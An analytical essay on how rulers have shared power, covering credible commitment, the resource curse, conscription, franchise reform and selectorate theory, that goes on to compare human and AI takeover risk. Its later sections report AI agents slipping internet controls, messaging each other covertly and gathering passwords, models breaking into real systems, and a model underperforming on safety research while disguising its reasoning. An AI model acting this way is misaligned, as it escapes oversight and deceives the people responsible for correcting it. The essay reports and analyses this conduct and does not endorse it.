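*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) defends the importance of 1688 by looking at how much people lent the English Crown. Charging an untrustworthy king a higher rate gives him more reason to default, so it is safer to lend him less and for a shorter time. Before 1693 nobody willingly made the Crown a long-term loan, but by 1715 its long-term debt was £29.6 million.

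Cox thinks the most important change was that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, while William at first got the customs duties for six months. Cox measures Parliament's hold over a monarch as

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

Here T is the yearly revenue that will lapse in n years unless Parliament renews it, P is the permanent revenue, and r is the monarch's discount rate. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which £2.2 million could lapse within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threat of losing it was worth £2 million, or 69 per cent of their revenue, compared with 7 per cent for James II.

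The timing also suggests that Parliament's control of revenue mattered. William resisted giving Parliament a veto over new public debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and some of his customs revenue was about to expire. He gained a lot from sharing power, which made the English state much stronger. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, were about three times as high by 1700.

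But other rulers borrowed without sharing power. According to figures Cox quotes, France could borrow at 5 per cent in the early 1690s and Austria at 5 to 6 per cent, while the English Crown was paying 10 per cent for short loans. Cox thinks lenders trusted kings on the continent to be able to repay because those kings had broken their parliaments and could raise taxes by themselves. If that is right, a ruler's need for money leads to shared power only where other people control the money.

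### Oil and the need for taxpayers

A government that sells oil needs its taxpayers less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross proposed three ways oil could keep autocrats in power. They can use oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, or to pay for more police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually help democracy. Ross found at least limited support for all three.

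The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this idea in 2011. Oil-rich countries may have been autocratic for older reasons, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and other natural resources to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on such resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

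Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the period since. For most of the twentieth century, a few Western companies took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then those countries' governments nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without much oil became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and five times as often as those producing at least $500.

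Andersen and Ross also objected to the count of 45 countries. Many oil states had become a little more democratic, but states without oil had become much more so. An oil state can therefore improve and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil.

Declining oil production provides a useful further test, because rulers find it hard to predict the year when production will peak. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries where production had fallen for at least ten years after a peak. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points above that trend, on a scale of 0 to 100. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of national output within ten years, while protests became more common and elections more competitive.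 These countries still remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Other researchers are less convinced that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and civil rights. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that oil income protected autocracies from rival autocrats but not from democratization. Oil income was also associated with higher military spending, which may have deterred coups. In Bergougui and Murshed's (2020) study of 100 developing countries, oil seemed to harm democracy when the comparison ignored countries' existing institutions. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil money helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

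These results fit together fairly well if oil money helps whoever already holds power, whether an elected government or a dictator. The argument about taxpayers also has some direct support. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on government revenue and found that oil harms democracy mainly by changing where a government's money comes from. They found that this happens slowly, so a sudden rise in the oil price is unlikely to change a political system within a year or two.

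### Soldiers and strikers

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. In the fifth century BC, an anonymous critic of Athenian democracy admitted that it was fair for the poor to have more say than the rich, because the poor rowed the warships that made the city powerful. Swedish campaigners for the vote made a similar argument around 1900 with the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun".

Britain's reform of 1918 is one of the clearest cases of military service leading rulers to share power. About 40 per cent of British men could not vote before the First World War, and many of them served in it. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those who had served in the war from the age of 19. It took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years. These rules are hard to explain unless legislators saw the vote partly as a reward for fighting.

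The same law gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test, themselves or through their husbands. Most of the women in the munitions factories were too young to benefit, although many people described the change as a reward for women's war work. Women in New Zealand had won the vote in 1893 without any mass war. Military need therefore explains only part of the widening of the vote.

States also kept mass armies for a long time without granting equal votes. Prussia had conscription from 1814, but until 1918 it divided voters into three classes by the tax they paid. The richest voters, about 4 per cent, had as much voting weight as the poorest 80 per cent. Russia made all men liable for service in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Rulers have little reason to bargain with conscripts unless the conscripts might refuse to fight, and that risk is greatest in a long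 war with heavy losses.

Soldiers may get a share of the wealth even where they get no new voting rights. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries which mobilised large armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than countries which stayed out. Politicians argued that if the state could conscript the poor to fight, it could also take wealth from the rich.

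Workers can put similar pressure on a government by stopping work. In April 1893 Belgium's parliament rejected a proposal to give all men the vote, and the Workers' Party called a general strike. Within about a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, which increased the electorate roughly tenfold. It also gave up to two extra votes to men with property or education. A bigger strike in 1902 failed to abolish those extra votes. A ruler whose machines could replace both strikers and conscripts would not face such pressure.

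### A promise that nobody believes

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that a ruler often can't prevent a revolt by paying the people who threaten it instead of giving them a permanent say in government, because they don't believe the payments will last. Revolts are hard to organise, so most of the time the elite is safe and has no reason to keep paying.

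Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a recession, when they have less to lose (Acemoglu and Robinson, *A Theory of Political Transitions*). Suppose also that people value a unit of income next year at 0.9 of a unit now. After its costs, a revolution would give the poor 4 units a year for ever, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 today.

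The elite can pay at most 10 units in any one year. It promises 5 a year for ever, which would be worth 50, and the poor would accept this if they believed it. But they expect the payments to stop when the danger passes. Even if the elite pays the full 10 now and in every future year when a revolt is possible, that is worth only

10 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 19

This is less than 40, so the poor revolt. But if the poor can vote, they can set the payment at 5 every year. The elite loses some of its income but avoids losing everything.

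If the poor could instead threaten a revolt in six years out of ten, the payments would be worth 64, enough to prevent a revolution without giving anyone a vote. Rulers should therefore share less power when unrest is frequent than when it is rare.

Russian evidence fits this prediction. In 1864 the tsar's government set up elected local assemblies and decided how many seats peasants would get in each district. Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger found in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018) that peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often in the preceding years. But officials may also have given those peasants fewer seats because they trusted them less.

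The model's main weakness is that an elite may be able to take the vote back. In October 1905, after a lost war and a general strike, Tsar Nicholas II promised Russia an elected parliament. By June 1907 the danger had passed, and he dissolved the parliament and changed the electoral law to favour landowners. Many elected presidents have reversed democratic reforms too. A vote is a more reliable promise than money only if the people who receive it can defend it, for example because they have strong parties or unions, or because soldiers would refuse to help take it away.

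### Britain in 1832

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is a good test of whether fear of revolt made an elite share power. The act gave seats to growing industrial cities and the vote to middle-class men with enough property. It increased the electorate from 2–3 per cent of England's population to 4–6 per cent. Charles Grey, the prime minister who proposed it, told the House of Lords that he meant to prevent a revolution by "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

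Farm labourers began to riot in Kent in August 1830, and the Swing riots, as they became known, spread across the countryside that winter. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many were within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. One election took place just before most of the riots, and the next, in the spring of 1831, was effectively a referendum on reform. Candidates who supported reform gained more seats in constituencies with more riots nearby. In the simplest analysis, the riots accounted for about half of the national increase in pro-reform members.

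Places with riots might have been turning towards reform anyway. Aidt and Franck checked that the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before them. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where they began, so places closer to it by road had more of them. When Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks to estimate the riots' effect, the estimates were even larger. These are less certain, because places near Sevenoaks are also near London and might have differed in other ways.

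On 22 March 1831 the reform bill passed an early stage in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members voted with events in the places they represented. Rural riots made no difference. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if they or their areas stood to gain from it. The bill would have failed if any one of these influences had been absent, but this is little evidence of which mattered most, because the majority was only one vote.

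Where people lived may explain why the same riots influenced voters but not members of parliament. The voters lived mostly in small market towns, near where rioters burned barns and broke machines. Most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, and many had a home in London.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits the outcome only loosely. It explains why an elite would give the vote to people who might overthrow it, but the farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The government hanged 19 of them and shipped nearly 500 to Australia. Two years after the reform, Parliament made it harder for the poor to get public relief. Grey's policy makes more sense as an attempt to win over the middle class before it joined forces with the poor. Aidt, Leon and colleagues found in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that serious threats of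 revolution led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in modern Africa, but they note that many large demonstrations achieved no obvious reform.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

The size of the winning coalition also affects how much a ruler can keep. To see why in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theory, suppose 1,000 people (the selectorate) are eligible to join the coalition and the ruler has a budget of 100.

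| | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's share of the whole budget | 10 | 0.2 |
| A defector's chance of a place in the next coalition | 1% | 50% |
| The least the leader must pay out each year | 10.1 | 18.2 |

The last row comes from a simplified version of their model. A challenger can offer the whole budget for one year to those who help remove the leader, but will then choose a new coalition at random from everyone eligible. To keep supporters loyal, the leader must pay them at least

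(1 − δ)R / (1 − δW/S)

in total each year. R is the budget, W the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. δ is the value today of one unit next year, again 0.9. With a coalition of 10, supporters are afraid to defect because they would probably never get another place, and the leader can keep almost 90. The leader can still keep nearly 82 with a coalition of 500. If all 1,000 people belonged to the coalition, the leader could keep nothing.

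A larger coalition also changes what the leader spends the money on. Suppose the leader could spend the 100 on clean water that is worth 0.5 to each of the 1,000 people. Members of the coalition of 500 would prefer the water to 0.2 each in cash, but members of the coalition of 10 would prefer 10 each in cash, even though the water is worth 500 to the population.

Leaders therefore have good reason to keep their coalition small, so the theory needs another factor to explain why they sometimes widen it. Smith (2022) argues that leaders widen the coalition when they mainly fear a popular revolt and shrink it when they mainly fear a coup. Both dangers may grow if people think the leader's health is failing.

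The theory has been hard to test because nobody can directly observe whose support a ruler needs. The original index of coalition size used features such as whether the army was in power and how openly a country chose its leader. Critics pointed out that common measures of democracy rely on much of the same information, so the tests could not separate the effect of a large coalition from that of democracy in general. Some also doubt that a dictatorship's formal rules show who its important supporters are.

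Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) responded in *A new indicator of coalition size* with a new index based on V-Dem's data. It was generally better than eight common indicators of a country's type of government at predicting 30 measures of what governments provide. This answers part of the criticism, but the index still relies on the kind of information that goes into measures of democracy.

*Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that dictators face stronger limits when they share power with only a few people, because a large group finds it hard to act together. If so, adding supporters doesn't always make a ruler more accountable. The argument may not apply to democracies, where elections let millions of voters remove a leader on the same day without organising a plot. But a dictator who adds 500 people to a ruling party without giving them a secret vote may become safer.

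### What people gain when rulers share power

Subjects can gain fairer road spending from democracy, as in Kenya, and also lower infant mortality. In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2012), Masayuki Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. After the Cold War, deaths before the first birthday fell by about 12 per 1,000 births following democratisation. Because he compared siblings, the fall can't be explained by healthier families living in more democratic countries, although other changes at the same time could have helped.

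It is harder to tell whether democracy makes countries richer. Autocracies often become democratic after an economic crisis, so in a simple comparison the effects of the crisis or the recovery may look like effects of democracy. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson accounted for each country's earlier economic performance, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They estimated that becoming democratic raises income per person by about 20 per cent over 25 years, or 0.7 per cent a year. They got similar results when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would change. This test is imperfect, because such waves could also raise income by bringing more trade or aid.

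Autocracies may overstate their economic growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with changes in how bright countries were at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. An autocracy whose economy grew by 2 per cent a year would therefore report 2.7 per cent, and after 25 years its reported income would be about 19 per cent too high. If countries stop exaggerating once they become democratic, official data will make democracy look worse for growth than it is.

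The poor don't necessarily get the redistribution that Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests. In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), the same four economists found that democracies collect more tax, but found no consistent fall in inequality. They suggest that the rich may keep much of their influence after everyone gets the vote, or that the middle class may direct the new spending to itself.

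## How the record is weighed against the danger of misaligned superintelligence

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Vitalik Buterin described two fears about advanced AI, both of which he took seriously. One is that an AI outside human control kills everyone. The other is that people try to prevent this by giving one organisation all the power over AI, and so create a totalitarian world government that nobody can escape.

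Buterin put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent, down from 10 per cent a year earlier. He lowered it mainly because AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before, but that reason is now out of date because of later progress. Wiblin's estimate was around 10 per cent. Neither gave a separate number for a permanent world dictatorship, though Wiblin said it worried him only slightly less than misaligned AI.

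Wiblin suggested that arguments about AI safety are often really about how far people trust authority. He grew up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, under governments that made mistakes but were broadly benevolent. Buterin, who comes from Russia, described how the police there let a protest go ahead, identify the people in it with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors at night days or weeks later. He also thought distrust of authority went well beyond libertarians, since many people might accept their own government as ruler of the world, but far fewer would accept one picked at random from the major powers.

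The government people grew up under may explain why they disagree, but it doesn't show who is right, because one country's government over one childhood is a very small sample. Base rates from earlier periods and other countries are better evidence, such as the finding that outside the strongest democracies about one president in three stayed in office beyond a last term.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, changed his mind after hearing the interview. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he explains that he used to dismiss the fear of rulers because he expected that no human would control a superintelligence and, as a Westerner, thought centralised power was fairly safe. He came to doubt both assumptions. He argued that developers will probably build AI that follows their instructions, because that looks easier and safer than giving it good values of its own,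 and that governments will then take charge of it. He also thought that the people who want power most, and fight for it most viciously, tend to get it.

Herd warned that a democracy in control of such an AI "only needs to fail once", because the new dictator might then rule for ever. But he added that the democracy only has to last until it has used the AI to settle on values that people can accept. The risk depends heavily on how long that takes. With a hypothetical 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a democracy would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting two hundred.

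### The argument from recorded cases

The argument for fearing rulers more than AI is that we should judge future dangers by the past. People who controlled armies and police have abused that power in a great many known cases, while no AI has ever taken over a country.

How often rulers abuse power is a separate question from how much harm they do, and most recorded abuses are small or temporary. Favouritism towards a leader's birthplace, for example, usually takes a tiny fraction of national output. The worst rulers killed millions of people, but none of them ruled the world and all of them eventually died or lost power. Neither humans nor AI have ever carried out a global takeover, so the record has no cases of either to compare. The many lesser abuses by rulers should be compared with lesser misbehaviour by AI.

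The absence of AI takeovers is also weak evidence that they are unlikely. If something has failed to happen in *n* comparable trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible probability at about 3/*n*, because if the probability were higher, the chance of seeing no cases would be below 5 per cent. If none of the 234 presidents who reached their last term since 2000 had stayed on, the limit would be 1.3 per cent, which would be reassuring. For superintelligence, *n* is zero, so the rule gives no limit. Counting ordinary chatbots as trials would make *n* enormous, but they are too weak to take over anything, so their failure to do so is almost no evidence about superintelligence.

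An AI takeover that caused extinction would also leave nobody to record it. Suppose ten civilisations each build a superintelligence, and five of these systems wipe out the civilisations that built them. Historians in the other five would all report that this has never happened. Survivors therefore cannot take much comfort from their clean record, and waiting for a first case is a poor plan if it might kill everyone, though this argument doesn't make the danger any larger. The point applies only to extinction, since people who lived through a takeover could write about it.

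Some smaller incidents may be missing from the record because nobody looked for them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems months earlier. It checked only after its rival OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said that nobody knows how widespread hacking by autonomous AI is (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

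These objections show that we cannot infer safety from an empty record, but they don't show that an AI takeover is likely. A takeover would require AI to become far more capable than people, have goals that conflict with theirs and get past their safeguards, and any of these steps could fail. We don't need a comparable chain of assumptions to believe that a person with unlimited power might do terrible things. The historical record therefore justifies more confidence about the human danger, but that danger isn't necessarily larger, because the poorly understood risk from AI could turn out to be high or low.

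### Conquest as a precedent for AI

James Miller uses much of the same history as evidence about AI in his essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which collects cases in which a more capable newcomer took control of a larger population. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expeditionary force and local allies. Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards, captured the Inca emperor and dismantled the command structure that held millions of people together. British settlers in Australia seized land and treated Aboriginal institutions as if they barely existed, and European governments divided Africa among themselves by negotiation. Miller compares a superintelligence to the conquerors and humanity to the people they conquered.

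The same event can therefore support either fear. Leopold's Congo shows both what a man did with absolute power and what happened to people who faced an opponent with better weapons and organisation and little interest in their welfare.

Miller also argues that agents with very different aims tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any aim. AI researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. The British East India Company set out to make money from trade and ended up with its own army, taxes and laws. The Bolsheviks and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 wanted very different societies, but both moved quickly to control the army, the police and the press.

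Whether the historical record is evidence about AI depends largely on why rulers cling to power. If they do so for specifically human reasons, such as greed or the fear of prison after a coup, an AI might not share them. But if power is useful for whatever else they want, an AI with an ambitious goal would have the same reason to keep it. Past rulers had both kinds of motive. Idi Amin feared his own army, while Mao and the Khmer Rouge needed power to remake society. We can't determine from history alone how much each kind of motive matters, because every ruler in it was human.

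Miller chose cases in which the stronger side won, so, like a list of notorious dictators, they can't show how often such things happen. The stronger side sometimes loses, as Italy did when Ethiopia defeated its invading army at Adwa in 1896. The Spaniards also had a good deal of luck. Cortés found subject peoples who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war among people already weakened by disease. A superintelligence might need similar help at first, though it might also be better at finding it. The analogy may also understate the danger, because conquerors usually wanted labour and tribute, which gave them some reason to keep their subjects alive, and an AI might want neither.

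### What misaligned AI has done so far

Developers have begun to publish evidence of misaligned behaviour in their own models. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* still described seriously harmful scheming as a future risk. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. In artificial tests, one OpenAI model deliberately withheld or distorted information 13 per cent of the time, and extra training reduced this to 0.4 per cent.

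Less than a year later, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when several of them got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were supposed to work separately but found ways to leave one another messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work.

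OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and attributes it mainly to attempts to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised, but carried on. Others stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles the power-seeking that Miller describes, though it was on a small scale and aimed at a test score.

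Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to escape oversight.

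These incidents are hard to turn into a base rate because most AI systems on a given day have no chance to break into anything, just as most presidents in a given year have no term limit to evade. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as these four incidents. But a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and few of those can have put a model in a similar position. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

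In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did less work than it could on safety research, without telling anyone. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, researchers wrote pairs of coding tasks with identical technical content. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

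The cause may be misplaced caution. When OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75. The company found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as a strategy, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the reasoning. But *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who took the surprise as a sign that the developers don't know what is going on inside their models.

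A model that secretly does less than people ask is misaligned, even if it has reasonable doubts about the request. But a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys, so a model with ethical doubts about its orders might obstruct a human takeover.

OpenAI also cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly deceived people more in internal tests than its predecessors, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

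Some results are more encouraging. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI also found Astra more likely to disguise its reasoning, which makes a good result harder to trust.

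These incidents show that misaligned AI is not purely hypothetical, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI takeover. The models acted to pass tests or avoid troubling work, and none is known to have tried to gain lasting control over people. Their behaviour is about as far from an AI takeover as a president's attempt to evade a term limit is from a permanent world dictatorship.

### Comparing the expected losses

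To compare the two dangers, it helps to separate three quantities:

expected loss = probability × share of value lost × permanence

The probability is the chance that the takeover happens. The share of value lost is how much worse the world is during the takeover than it would be if nobody took over. Permanence is the fraction of the future for which the takeover lasts, so a takeover that never ends has a permanence of 1.

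Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human takeover has a probability of 10 per cent and would destroy 40 per cent of the future's value, while an AI takeover has a probability of 5 per cent and would destroy 90 per cent. If both would be permanent, the expected losses are

human takeover: 0.10 × 0.40 × 1 = 4.0 per cent

AI takeover: 0.05 × 0.90 × 1 = 4.5 per cent

The AI takeover is the larger danger here although it is only half as likely. But the two results are close, and modest changes can reverse the order:

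| Change to the invented numbers | Human takeover | AI takeover | Larger expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.5% | AI |
| Human rule destroys 50% of value | 5.0% | 4.5% | Human |
| Human takeover has a probability of 12% | 4.8% | 4.5% | Human |
| AI rule destroys 70% of value | 4.0% | 3.5% | Human |
| AI takeover has a probability of 4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | Human |
| Human rule lasts for half of the future | 2.0% | 4.5% | AI |

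With the original losses, a human takeover is the larger danger only if it is more than 2.25 times as likely as an AI takeover, so just showing that it is more likely does not settle the question.

The share of value lost can exceed 100 per cent, because a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. Suppose the human ruler has a one in ten chance of being so cruel that the loss is 200 per cent, and that otherwise the loss is 40 per cent as before. The average loss rises to 56 per cent and the expected loss to 5.6 per cent, which is again more than the figure for AI. An unlikely but extreme outcome can therefore decide the comparison, and this also applies to AI if there is some chance that it would cause suffering on that scale.

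The two probabilities also depend on each other, because a human takeover requires AI that obeys and an AI takeover requires AI that doesn't. The invented probabilities would result if AI had an 80 per cent chance of being obedient, with a 12.5 per cent chance of a human takeover if it was and a 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover if it wasn't. If better research raised the chance of obedience to 90 per cent, the expected loss from AI takeover would fall from 4.5 to 2.25 per cent, while the expected loss from human takeover would rise from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent. The total would still fall, from 8.5 to 6.75 per cent, but human takeover would now account for twice as much of it as AI takeover, even though the chance of a human takeover with obedient AI had stayed at 12.5 per cent.

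History provides evidence on how often people try to seize power and how they treat those they rule. It is much less help in judging whether their rule would be permanent, which no past case can establish. The share of value lost also depends on what someone cares about. A dictator with advanced AI might let everyone live in great comfort. Someone who cares mainly about comfort would call that a small loss, but someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves might call it a disaster.

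### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) doubts that even a bad human ruler would be better than an AI with strange goals. He begins by comparing average humans with average AIs. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can watch it far more closely than parents can watch a child. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person.

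But the people or AIs who seize power would differ from the average, and comparing only those who would seize it can reverse the result. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AIs' scores also follow a bell curve, with a higher mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows what future AIs will value. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI takeover could be worse than a human one even if AIs were usually nicer than people.

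Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the effect for AI. An AI could have good aims and still seize power to pursue them, if its developers had failed to teach it to respect the law and accept human control. A takeover would be strong evidence of that failure but only moderate evidence that the AI's other values were bad. He also expects AI to care about things humans can recognise, since it learns from human concepts.

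Davidson thinks a human takeover could select strongly for bad character, because people willing to take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some are sadistic or vengeful. An AI with alien goals would have little reason to torture anybody. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, unless they followed the AI's advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

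The historical record is useful because it consists of people who held power, so it already reflects much of the selection for who gains it. But Leopold II inherited his throne, so selection can't explain everything. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium while he was responsible for mass death in the Congo, where nothing limited his power. If the lack of limits matters more than the ruler's character, choosing a nicer ruler would help less than Davidson's argument suggests, and the same might be true of a nicer AI.

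Davidson gives some reasons against his own view. A ruler who is completely secure and enormously rich has less need to hurt people. Future AI may also learn mostly from automated tasks, such as programming, that reward it for results and not for kindness. Such an AI might use the future for something of almost no value to anyone.

The 2026 incidents make that second worry more serious. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Astra's tendency to hold back on safety research also grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Anthropic, however, found that the biased reasoning behind its own incidents did not increase during reinforcement learning and has become less common in newer models. Automated rewards therefore seem able to produce bad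 habits, but don't always.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, raised several objections in the comments on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because if it is hard, an AI is more likely both to take over and to have bad values if it does. Another commenter argued that an AI's good behaviour in training is weak evidence of its goals, because a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it could take over, whatever those goals were.

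Several commenters thought an AI was much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction. They argued that hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and that most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. They added that people's situation can improve later as long as they survive. A critic replied that Hitler spared some groups partly because he needed their help, and that a ruler like him with machines that could replace everyone might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity and keep AI for company.

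This exchange matters for the share of value lost. If people living under a tyrant have a real chance of recovery, human takeover has a lower permanence than extinction, which has a permanence of 1. If the tyrant can prevent any recovery, that difference mostly disappears. Extinction seems more likely under a misaligned AI than under a human ruler, since a ruler who wanted to be admired or feared would have to keep some people alive. But this doesn't answer Davidson's argument about cruelty, because the people a sadistic ruler kept alive could be worse off than if they had died.

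### Rankings and forecasts

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem in the world and places the concentration of power through AI in the same "highest priority" group. It bases its concern about people concentrating power through AI partly on history, including the Khmer Rouge. But it also puts a fair amount of weight on the ordinary moral intuition that a handful of people should not decide everyone's future, and it calls its more specific arguments about harm more brittle.

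This ranking is advice about what to work on, so it also depends on how neglected a problem is and how easy it would be to solve. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working specifically on power concentration caused by AI. A smaller danger can rank above a larger one if hardly anybody is working on it, so we can't infer directly from the list which takeover would be worse or more likely.

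Surveys are not much more help, because they rarely ask for both probabilities in a comparable form. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. About 73 per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. A level of concern can't be compared with a probability, and the question about extinction did not separate harm by misaligned AI from harm by people using it.

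The answers also changed with the wording. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcomes resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was higher, at 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so small differences between such estimates mean little.

Individual writers have estimated the probability of each danger, but over different periods. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century, a twentieth of Ord's figure. But Caplan made his guess before most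 of the progress in AI that has led people to worry about permanent dictatorship, and there is no reason to expect the risk to be the same in every century.

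## Whether the past is a guide once rulers can do without people

Every past ruler needed other people. Stalin could not collect Ukraine's grain by himself, and Leopold needed agents, sentries and village chiefs to get his rubber. These helpers could refuse, cheat or rebel, which limited what a ruler could do. If advanced AI did their work, future rulers might be harder to remove than any past ruler, and they might behave differently.

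| What limited past rulers | Example | What AI would have to do to remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers could disobey | South Korean special forces did not drag lawmakers out of parliament in 2024 | Replace soldiers and police |
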